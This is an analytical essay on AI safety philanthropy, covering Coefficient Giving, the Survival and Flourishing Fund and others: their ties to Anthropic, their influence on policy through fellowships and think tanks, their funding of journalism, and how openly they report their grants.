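Since the transfer, the couple no longer profit personally if Anthropic does well, although they would have more to give away. Even that incentive is small, because Moskovitz has about $11 billion and Good Ventures has about $10 billion, so a $500 million stake is about 2.4% of their combined money. If the stake had quadrupled since then, it would still be less than a tenth of the total.

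### Ties to Anthropic and the charge of bias

Money is only one of the ties between the funders and Anthropic.

| Person | Role at a funder | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | led Open Philanthropy, alone or jointly, until 2023 | husband of its president, Daniela Amodei; employee since January 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | long directed AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy | director until 2024 |
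| Joe Carlsmith | researcher at Open Philanthropy from 2019 to 2025 | employee since late 2025; plans to accept shares |
| Dustin Moskovitz | main donor to Coefficient Giving's work | investor in 2021; stake now in a nonprofit vehicle |
| Jaan Tallinn | main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund | leader of the 2021 funding round |

Karnofsky helped run the largest funder of AI safety for about two years while his wife, Daniela Amodei, was running Anthropic. Critics also point to friendships between the two organisations' senior staff, and some think these distort judgment more than money does. Karnofsky, for example, was close to Amodei and her brother long before Anthropic existed. Such ties are harder to remove than a financial interest like Moskovitz's shares, because staff can't be expected to end their friendships.

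*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is unusually frank about a conflict of this kind. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer can set standards for testing, share evidence of danger and support regulation, but he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

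When a reader asked why he was comfortable taking shares, Carlsmith agreed that they could bias him. He still planned to accept them, partly because he could donate the money and partly for his own freedom and security. He also planned to reconsider as he learned more about the job. His openness lets readers judge his motives, but it does not prevent the shares from biasing him. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion did not think that owning shares affected their own decisions much, but a biased person would also think this.

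Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes the most serious accusation. She says Coefficient Giving does not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer reported this even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which is slight evidence that the funder does not keep its grantees from airing criticism of Anthropic or itself. But Coefficient Giving hopes to advise new donors, and Anthropic's founders and staff are likely to be among the largest, so Coefficient Giving has a further reason to stay on good terms with them.

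The donors have publicly responded to concerns about conflicts of interest mainly by pointing to the transfer of the Anthropic shares. The transfer addresses conflicts arising from personal profit, but not those arising from friendship or marriage.

Coefficient Giving could also have turned down PauseAI US because it disagrees with the group's campaign to halt AI development. Tuna compares AI to nuclear energy, which she says the United States regulated almost out of existence after early accidents. She wants thoughtful rules that come early enough to prevent accidents and leave room for innovation. Someone with that view has an honest reason not to fund such a campaign, though the people Tuna knows may have influenced her view.

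Tallinn's record also counts against a simple financial explanation. He led Anthropic's first large funding round and owns part of the company, but this has evidently not stopped him from funding people who want to restrain it. He asks his recommenders to look for ways to slow AI development, and they have supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Oliver Habryka, a harsh critic of Open Philanthropy, agreed that its ties to Anthropic were a problem but thought it had a much broader one: it had become too afraid of bad publicity to fund anyone controversial. He listed many groups that he believed could no longer get its money, including summer camps for talented teenagers. Refusing to fund a summer camp doesn't benefit Anthropic, so general caution explains these exclusions better than the Anthropic ties do. But guesses about whom a funder has excluded are often wrong. Habryka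 also suspected, with considerable doubt, that Redwood could no longer get a grant, but Coefficient Giving has since promised it more than $70 million.

The ties are real, but Elmore's explanation of the refusal is unproven. One test would be to compare applicants whose success would hurt Anthropic with equally controversial applicants whose success would not. If Coefficient Giving rejected the first group much more often, that would be strong evidence for her explanation. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't know who applied.

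### Did the early bets speed up AI?

Moskovitz gives almost no weight to the idea that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. After reviewing messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so created its for-profit company and raised money from investors before 2019, or that its first backers might have given more. He hopes the grant even slowed things down.

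A commenter on the EA Forum replied that research at the leading edge is partly luck. In his analogy, OpenAI pays $1 million for each ball it draws from an urn, and one ball in a hundred is a breakthrough that attracts the next investors. If OpenAI had $100 million without the grant, it had a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and the $30 million grant raised that to 73%. If it had access to $1 billion, it was almost certain to succeed without the grant, so the grant made almost no difference.

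Moskovitz thought this was a poor analogy. He had been on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen it raise money several times by reaching smaller milestones and telling investors a good story. His experience makes it less likely that OpenAI's survival depended on one dramatic result. But he was defending his own donation, and the billion dollars OpenAI had been promised was not guaranteed.

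The case against the donors is stronger if it focuses on people. Dario Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he urged the company to scale up its language models as fast as possible while delaying their release. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that even Google did not invest heavily in this approach until ChatGPT showed that it could sell. If she is right, the technology would have arrived later without OpenAI, and everyone who lent OpenAI credibility shares some responsibility.

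One defender of the grant guessed that people with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. He thought most of them would have worked there without the grant. If the grant caused 5% of the speedup, it removed between nine days and eight weeks of preparation time. If donors are spending $1 billion a year on AI safety when advanced AI arrives, that lost time is equivalent to between $25 million and $150 million worth of work. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows that an endorsement could easily do more harm than $30 million of computing power and salaries.

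The benefit could also be large. The same defender thought that a 5% greater focus on alignment at OpenAI would be well worth speeding up the AI race by 0.001%. If transformative AI is ten years away, that is about 53 minutes, and almost anyone would accept that trade. Another commenter was inclined to think that a speed-up of 0.1%, or less than four days, would outweigh the same benefit, but he was so unsure that a good argument could have changed his mind. Nobody has measured the speed-up or the improvement, so people on both sides mostly rely on their opinion of OpenAI.

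Tallinn believes that venture capitalists would have invested an equivalent amount in Anthropic if he had not, perhaps on better terms for the founders. He thinks the founders chose investors like him to limit the profit motive's influence on their early strategy. He also concedes that having investors known to care about safety may have helped the founders recruit.

In 2022 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic needed models close to the state of the art to study their dangers, but should not race ahead of other developers. Anthropic has since become one of the leaders, and its rivals have to keep up with it. Carlsmith still feels worse when he imagines today's industry without Anthropic. That may be the right comparison for someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic now, but a critic of the 2021 investment would compare today's industry with one that might have developed more slowly from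 the start.

The donors' money probably did little to speed up AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic could have raised it elsewhere. The donors' approval was harder to replace, because an ordinary venture capitalist could not have told worried young researchers that the people who feared AI most considered either company a good place to work.

But if the donors' money was easy to replace, it also gave them little power over the founders. Tallinn can't claim both that Anthropic would have managed well without him and that his investment made it much safer. Karnofsky was in a stronger position at OpenAI because he was a director, and a director has a vote even if the company doesn't need his money.

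## Funding work on AI policy

A law can bind every AI developer, including those that would not give a concerned donor a board seat. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI policy when few people in the field shared its interest in transformative AI. It hoped that by the time governments were ready to act, they would have workable proposals and people who understood them. It has funded think tanks, fellowships that place specialists in government offices, advocacy, and journalism. By September 2026, senior members of the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name.

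### Having proposals ready

Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* illustrates the idea with a story from 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart and its nuclear weapons seemed likely to reach terrorists or hostile states. Two American foundations paid for a task force on the problem. Its experts presented a report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated about 7,600 warheads.

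Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. But when the experts briefed the two men, both were already working on a similar plan. The foundations may have improved the law or sped up its passage without being the reason it passed. They also had the advantage that hardly anyone in Washington opposed keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists.

Muehlhauser often could not tell whether achieving an AI policy goal would help or do harm, a problem he calls sign uncertainty. The chance of harm often lowered a goal's expected value so much that Open Philanthropy did not prioritize it.

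In 2020 he therefore favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, training for able people, and advice to governments and companies. He funded advocacy only for goals that staff had come to believe in, such as better methods of checking that an AI system is reliable. This approach reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because the people whose training he funded will eventually support one policy or another.

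The organisation has since become more willing to name laws it likes. Berger and Oehlsen's list of valuable work, only some of which they funded, includes California's SB 53, which sets safety requirements for large AI developers. They want rules to be proportionate to the risks and are often sceptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms. They also think safety needs support from both parties.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited work on six subjects: technical tools for enforcing rules, government policy, the policies of AI companies, international agreements, law, and analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Applicants had to explain plausibly how their project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Staff wanted policy ideas detailed enough for officials to debate and implement, and typically offered new grantees $200,000 to $2 million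 a year. They had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely, but closed it on January 25, 2026, to spend more time looking for gaps themselves. This may help them fill urgent gaps, but it makes it harder for outsiders to point out gaps they have missed.

### The Horizon fellowships

Few congressional staff know much about AI, so the Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows' salaries while they work in government.

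Open Philanthropy helped set up Horizon in 2022 and put aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon says it now has many donors with a range of political views.

The fellowships attracted little public attention until Politico investigated them in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). At the time, three senators were leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department,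 the Department of Homeland Security and two congressional committees.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the funder had no control over the fellows. The table sets their answers beside what Bordelon found.

| Question | Answer from Horizon or Open Philanthropy | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the fellows? | Open Philanthropy played no active part in screening, training or placing them | In 2022 its own document said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks |
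| Did their beliefs matter? | Neither organisation screened for belief in long-term AI risks | The same document said the programme valued ideological diversity, but Horizon's page on the fellowship no longer has this wording |
| Who chose the offices? | Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices | Several fellows worked for senators leading on AI |
| Was Horizon independent? | It had its own legal entity and operated separately | It did not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy |

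These rules prevent a donor from giving a fellow orders. They do less to stop a funder from influencing who applies, because it can write a description that appeals to people who share its concerns without interviewing anyone. Several offices told Politico that senior staff supervised their fellows and the senator made the decisions. That is probably true, but an overworked office hires a specialist because it needs help making them.

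Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest. He described the programme as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that its donors or grantees were acting for financial gain.

Levine had the stronger argument about money. Critics feared that licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors, but OpenAI's Sam Altman supported licensing while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it, so the fellows could hardly have been serving both companies. But Stretton's rule also applies to donors who act from sincere belief, since they too gain when a sympathetic person drafts the bill.

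If applied strictly, the rule would stop a science association's fellow from working on research budgets, and Congress would have fewer people to consult besides lobbyists. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists can't overpower them. Until they do, a reasonable compromise would be to tell the public who pays each fellow and keep fellows from drafting bills that their funder is actively promoting.

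Lazzaro (2023) summed up the Politico story as Open Philanthropy covertly wielding influence. That describes the placements poorly, since Horizon listed many of them on its own website. It better describes the actions of Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds. In April 2023 he said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the draft was not final and that its funders had no influence over its recommendations.

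Other critics objected to the choice of subject. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that attention to human extinction would lead Congress to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University thought Congress would make only one serious attempt to regulate AI before it lost interest. Three years later, Congress has done little about either kind of risk. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes Congress as "nowhere to be seen" on AI policy, which makes it less likely that a network of advisers had taken over Washington.

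### Political attacks in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which suggests that Horizon worked with both parties. The paper also reported that Jim Banks, a Republican senator, had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best AI chips. His office would not say whether the fellow had helped with it. The fellow may have shaped the bill, but Banks may equally have wanted a fellow because he already cared about chips. A source close to Horizon told the paper that fellows disagree about export controls.

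OpenAI also subpoenaed nonprofits in 2025 for information about their funding. Answering a subpoena can be expensive for a small group, even if it has nothing to hide.

The attacks intensified sharply in September 2026. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology dangerous. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes the narrower charge that Anthropic's allies back the organisations issuing warnings about AI.

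The donors have ties to Anthropic, but some of them also support groups that want to restrain it. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Grants alone cannot explain that result. Funded research and journalism may have contributed, but Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were also loudly warning the public.

Critics on the left have the opposite complaint. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) argues that people who truly believed in these catastrophic risks would give up some of their preferred policies to prevent them. Coefficient Giving is open to this criticism because it is sceptical about regulating smaller harms, which makes it an awkward ally for people who care most about those harms.

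Coefficient Giving needs Republicans to trust it, and its older criminal justice grants also make that harder, though they had nothing to do with AI. Fox News criticised it for these grants, which totalled about $130 million and went mostly to progressive groups before the programme ended in 2021.

### Industry money and a larger Washington team

Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to spend money on politics. The industry also has a super PAC, Leading the Future, which can spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns. American charities can't campaign for candidates, but they can do some lobbying. In a typical advocacy grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI issues and develops policy.

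The funders' network may supply more of the ideas in AI policy, partly through fellows who can help senators write bills. But the industry may have more power to punish politicians who adopt those ideas, because super PACs can help vote them out of office. Leicht says that prominent industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI altogether.

Coefficient Giving is responding by expanding its operation in Washington. In July, its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take over American AI policy from Muehlhauser, whose team now concentrates on international policy. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving funded early on, and previously worked at two free-market research organisations. He wants philanthropy to make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the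 shelf".

In *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving expects each new grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Someone with $30 million would have to make between 15 and 150 grants of the size offered in the old call for proposals, and will be tempted to make a few much larger ones instead. Leicht warns that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most of which think alike about tactics, and that giving them large sums could provoke a backlash. The new team also plans to build institutions and coalitions across party lines, which would address his concern if it can find enough capable people outside the existing network.

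### Paying for journalism

Berger and Oehlsen value good journalism about AI because officials and voters can't respond to developments they don't know about. The main grantee for this work is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for fellowships and reporting and publishes the news site Transformer. Manifund's grant database entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists $26.0 million from 11 funders since 2022, with 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn.

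Tarbell now also funds established media. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) describes a programme that will distribute at least $10 million to newsrooms, media ventures and series by the end of 2027. According to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, and another NPR project will get $250,000.

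A partisan newsletter makes the best argument against this. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, by amuse, compares the funder to a patron who never tells a painter what to paint but hires only painters whose work he already likes, so the galleries fill up with one kind of picture. The author, who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated, applied for a Tarbell grant and said that a refusal would show that the center was buying a viewpoint. One refusal would show very little, since Tarbell could have many other reasons for turning him down. But he is right that a funder can favor a viewpoint just by choosing whom to fund, and this applies to fellowships and think tanks too.

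Transformer handles the problem fairly well. One of its articles, about where Anthropic employees might donate, disclosed that Coefficient Giving is the site's primary funder and that Longview and Jeff Kaufman have supported Tarbell. Kaufman, whom the article quoted, gave about $10,500 with Julia Wise. Readers can use such disclosures to allow for possible bias in an article, but they can't learn from them which stories nobody pursued.

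The NPR grants come from Tarbell, which is itself supported by Coefficient Giving. A listener who hears that Tarbell supports a programme would have to look up who supports Tarbell. NPR could solve this by naming Coefficient Giving on air.

The need for more coverage is less clear than it was when Tarbell started. Mowshowitz wrote in his 2025 guide to nonprofits that there was already plenty of technology reporting, and he wasn't sure that people who wanted to do it needed fellowships. The money may do more good paying for long investigations that newsrooms could not otherwise afford.

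### What the grants have changed

The clearest result is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Bordelon found that almost all of the center's money came from Open Philanthropy, which therefore deserves most of the credit for its existence, though this doesn't show how much safer CSET has made the world.

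RAND has the strongest claim to have influenced government rules. According to the Washington Examiner, its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's work had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Later that month, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

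Matheny had good reason to emphasise RAND's influence, and "informed" could mean that RAND contributed anything from a central idea to a minor detail. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million for AI research only six months earlier. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House, so officials would probably have listened to them without the grant. The United States had also imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China a year before, although CSET had begun studying the chip supply chain well before then.

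The grants therefore deserve some credit for the quality of the rules but little for the decision to have them. Even that credit depends on whether the rules last and do good. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The export controls survived longer, but they illustrate Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty, since they may slow a dangerous competitor or make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

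Open Philanthropy later gave RAND another $6 million to spend as Matheny chose, and he put it toward RAND's center for technology and security policy. The additional grant suggests that Open Philanthropy's staff were satisfied with RAND's work. Coefficient Giving says that the Institute for Progress has an outstanding record of counterfactual influence on policy, but its announcement of Watney's appointment does not name a law that would have been different without the institute.

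The funder's grantees have contradicted each other in public, which is one sign that it isn't simply buying conclusions. One grantee found that AI models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. Another, RAND, found that models at the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The studies looked at somewhat different conditions, and officials are better off having both.

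### Small steps or hard limits

Most of the rules Coefficient Giving favours would make companies test their models, report what they find and follow safety standards. Such rules can win votes from both parties, and a government can tighten them as it learns more. They also fit the views of Coefficient Giving's leaders, who think that AI will most likely turn out well and that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian countries. Tallinn and some other donors want governments to be able to stop AI development.

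The disagreement is partly about how great the danger is. People who expect the next few generations of AI to escape human control see little value in better reports about those systems, while people who think this unlikely see a forced halt as very expensive, and possibly dangerous if only some countries obey it.

It is also about tactics. A group that demands a halt may lose its access to officials, but it can make milder rules look moderate. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Leicht discusses, shows what the incremental approach can offer. It would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into national law and give more money to the government's center for AI standards. In return, Congress would override many state laws, as the industry has long wanted. An incrementalist may consider that a good bargain, while a donor who wants hard limits may think it gives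 up the states' power to impose them.

Hard limits are still a long way from becoming law. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown in September 2026, despite the warnings from Altman and Amodei. It still makes sense to work out the details now, because officials may want such limits only after a disaster and would then need answers within weeks. They would have to know how to check that a data centre has stopped training a model, who can order it to stop, and what to offer other countries in exchange for doing the same. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals covered parts of this work, including "red lines" for companies and international agreements. A think tank can do this research without campaigning for a halt, so a funder that opposes a halt today could still reasonably pay for it.

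## How much the funders disclose

A funder can disclose which grants it made, why it made them, what they achieved, and which applications it rejected. Most of the intermediaries name their grantees but say much less about their reasons, results, and rejections. The table shows what funders disclosed as of autumn 2026, based on their own sites and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for applicants and donors.

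| Funder | Grants made | Reasons | Results | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | most, some of them months late | a summary for most grants until mid-2025, now only for selected ones | a few successes and disappointments | nothing |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | total and number of grantees | private reports to donors | private reports to donors | nothing |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | most, with amounts | the donor's general priorities | no regular report | projects its recommenders would have funded with more money |
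| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | most | reports on grants up to March 2024, then project summaries | no regular review | acceptance rates in some reports |
| Transformative AI Fund | none yet | promised for selected grants | promised in quarterly reports | nothing promised |
| Manifund | all | regrantors' comments | selected successes | unfunded proposals are visible, usually without a reason |

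### How Open Philanthropy came to write less

Karnofsky (2014) recalled in *Challenges of Transparency* that when he and his colleagues started GiveWell, they wondered why big foundations wrote so little about the thinking behind their giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*, its staff at first generally published an in-depth account of each grant, including their hopes and reservations. They made occasional exceptions to save time or because a grantee was uncomfortable, and they didn't want these exceptions to look extremely unusual.

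Open Philanthropy stopped writing detailed accounts of its grants by default in September 2016. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) argued that GiveWell had to explain nearly everything because it asks the public to follow its recommendations, while Open Philanthropy only had to give well and share what it learned. It would still write at length about grants that illustrated its strategy, but most others would get a database entry with the date, amount and recipient. He also began to say "openness" instead of "transparency", which he thought implied completeness.

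Holden Karnofsky gave time as one reason Open Philanthropy was publishing less about its grants. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the case for working on AI risk, and they still gave only an outline. Much of the case lay in long conversations with experts, so general readers saw only part of it and rarely sent useful criticism. In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, he later called the lack of benefit from public discussion his biggest surprise. Program officers had also stopped writing one document for both colleagues and the public. Other staff now wrote the public version, which saved the officers' time but made each public write-up an extra task.

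The public grant pages then became shorter in stages. The 2017 OpenAI grant still had a long page, which disclosed the staff's personal ties to the company. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes a later policy, under which the communications team drafted a page for almost every grant and the grant's investigator checked it. In 2023 the organisation stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from old pages. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says the grant summaries ended in mid-2025. When Coefficient Giving described its faster approvals in September 2026, it wrote one sentence about the $160 million for Resolution.

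Coefficient Giving's documents are now inconsistent about how much it publishes. Its publishing policy promises the "vast majority" of grants, while its privacy policy promises only "many". Its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* tells grantees that the website will, by default, give basic information about every grant, including the rationale. That is hard to reconcile with current practice, now that Coefficient Giving has stopped publishing the summaries.

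### How good the reasons are

Staff time is a good excuse for disclosing little about small grants, but not about large ones. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. If they work 1,800 hours that year, a 20-hour write-up takes time in which they could have moved about $330,000. That is too much for explaining a $100,000 grant, but it would be only 0.2% of the money for Resolution.

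A second reason for keeping internal write-ups private is that staff can be candid in them. In 2014 Open Philanthropy wanted its public writing to be acceptable to the organisations it wrote about and also to give a complete account of its views, and much of this writing took weeks or months to get from draft to publication. Those aims conflict whenever staff have doubts. An investigator can tell colleagues that a director manages people badly, but is unlikely to say so on a website that the director's other donors read. This justifies keeping the internal write-up private, but the funder could still publish what it expects a grant to achieve, or how often its investigators' forecasts come true.

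Some grantees also have good reasons to stay anonymous. Open Philanthropy mentioned people in countries whose governments target charity workers, and others who simply wanted privacy. The LTFF's *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants worth $12.2 million. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.4 million of this, asked to be left out of the fund's public reports. That is roughly one grant in six and 12% of the money. The fund supported many individuals, who probably want privacy more often than organisations do.

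The LTFF's readers at least knew how much was missing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the LTFF's successor will also let readers see this, by keeping confidential grants out of its database but counting them in its totals. Coefficient Giving could publish a similar figure without exposing anyone.

Karnofsky's last group of reasons concerned controversy. Opponents could use a grant list to anticipate a policy campaign, people could misread a grant that took pages to explain, and staff could face harassment. The subpoenas of 2025 and the attacks from the Trump administration make this worry look better founded than it did in 2016. But the public has a stronger claim to know about a grant meant to change the law than about one for mathematics. For controversial grants, Karnofsky planned to delay publishing even the basic facts until staff had worked out how to present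 them, and expected this to be rare. A fixed deadline for disclosure, perhaps two years, would protect most campaigns while they are running and still let people judge them afterwards.

### Grants missing from Coefficient Giving's list

By November 1, 2026, the two Coefficient Giving funds that pay for AI safety had listed 88 grants for the year, worth $287 million. The organisation says it committed $352 million in August alone.

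Manifund names three of the missing grants: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for Tsimerman's mathematics institute. Together they are worth about as much as all 75 grants that the main AI fund listed. Coefficient Giving announced all three itself, but anyone who relied on the database would miss the funder's largest AI safety grant ever.

Delays in listing grants probably explain much of the gap. Coefficient Giving says it usually lists grants within a few months and sometimes waits for the grantee's announcement. Resolution announced its grant in July. Entries for 2025 were still arriving in 2026, and the count for that year rose from 226 to 232 between two editions of the bulletin.

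Coefficient Giving's policy also allows it to leave some grants out permanently, so delay doesn't explain every omission. The bulletin's compiler could not establish the total value of these grants. It can't be worked out from the 2025 totals either, because the $324 million listed by the main AI fund and Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million cover different kinds of work.

Tax records help only a little. American private foundations must list their grants in public returns, so outsiders can check what Good Ventures paid. But Coefficient Giving also sends grants through its own grantmaking company, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Those two charities manage money for many donors, and their returns don't show which donor funded which grant. Inside Philanthropy gives an asterisk to billionaires who publish good databases but pay through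 such channels. For comparison, the Gates Foundation's *Our commitment to transparency* describes a downloadable list with the name, amount, length and topic of each grant, and tax returns and audited accounts going back to 2000.

Coefficient Giving still discloses more than several of its peers. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made over 150 grants since 2023, but its website is a placeholder.

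### Reports for donors and reports for everyone

The LTFF's reports once gave several paragraphs of reasoning for a $20,000 grant. *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains why the fund's parent organisation replaced these reports with a list of grantees, amounts and project summaries. The post calls the old reports excellent but says they took up managers' time and came out too slowly. The database was supposed to be much more current.

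The Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) last narrative report covers May 2023 to March 2024. In late October 2026, EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter of 2026 to its grants database. The database then showed 13 LTFF grants worth $0.69 million for 2026, while EA Funds' own chart showed 18 worth $1.52 million. Readers lost the fund's reasons for its grants and didn't get prompt figures in exchange. EA Funds has also published no report explaining why the fund's recorded giving fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025.

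The Transformative AI Fund has promised to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. None of its grants were public by November 1, but the grant database had no third-quarter grants from EA Funds' other funds either.

Longview Philanthropy mainly reports to donors. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says that keeping these reports private lets its funds support riskier or confidential projects. Longview offers the Frontier AI Fund's report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000, so a researcher who wants to know whether the fund works has to ask a donor.

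The Emerging Challenges Fund, one of Longview Philanthropy's public funds, published reports, but it is closing and promises a final one in late 2026. The reports covered only a small part of Longview's giving, because the fund granted just over $3.5 million in four years, about 5% of what Longview directed in 2025 alone.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes full details of the amounts it grants but almost nothing about its reasons. A grant may not have a single reason, since a project can receive $300,000 because three recommenders each thought it fairly good or because one thought it excellent. The fund could show which was the case by publishing the recommenders' curves or notes with names removed.

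The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the recommenders would have supported beyond the money Tallinn provided. This is unusual information to publish about projects that missed out. Other donors can use the list to find projects to fund, and applicants can learn that they came close.

The fund was less open about some refusals in 2026. Its operating company admitted in September that the round had "created confusion and uncertainty", and that it had not processed some applications that recommenders wanted to fund. It had asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, but has named only four of the nine. The company says this panel has no power to decide, but unsuccessful applicants cannot tell whether another group in the same small field advised against their grant.

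On Manifund, anyone can read a proposal, see who funded it and usually find out why. The reasons can be brief. One regrantor quoted by Manifund gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong, and explained the grant in a couple of sentences about the value of Lightcone's main projects. Another gave the same amount, partly because Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders. Even a brief reason gives readers something to dispute, unlike a bare database entry. Readers can also see which proposals regrantors passed over. The Falcon Fund, one of the funds on the site, had attracted 17 proposals by November 1 and completed donations to three.

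Manifund's disclosure is weaker on results. *Regranting in 2026* argues that a handful of good results is enough to justify a hits-based programme. Its first example is the research group Timaeus, which started with $143,000 from four regrantors and later merged with Resolution. The argument has some merit, because the failures wouldn't matter if one success were clearly worth more than everything Manifund has spent. But somebody would still have to estimate the value of that success and subtract any harm done by the other grants. Resolution received $160 million after the merger, which shows that another funder was impressed but not that the work has made anyone safer.

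### What secrecy costs

A reader who knows only a grantee's name and the amount can't tell what the funder hoped would happen. Coefficient Giving may be paying Redwood to invent methods that AI companies will adopt, or to keep experts available for investigations like the one at Hugging Face. If companies ignore the methods, the grant fails at the first aim but could still achieve the second. A funder that never publicly says which outcome it wanted can call the grant a success if either one happens.

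Few outsiders check AI safety funders' work. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the organization approached eight possible evaluators of catastrophic-risk grants that year and found only one ready for assessment, Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy. The two funds it had relied on since 2023 are closing. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in 2027, once it has a record to examine, so the lack of evaluations doesn't prove that funders are avoiding scrutiny. Until then, donors to AI safety have no current verdict from Giving What We Can.

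Outside evaluations may be the best answer to the problem of confidential grants, because an evaluator can read the private files, including the unflattering parts, and publish only a judgment. When Giving What We Can assessed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, it looked at individual grants and generally found that the selection process worked as intended. Donors could learn from such an evaluation whether the reasons for the grants were good, though not whether the grants had reduced any risk.

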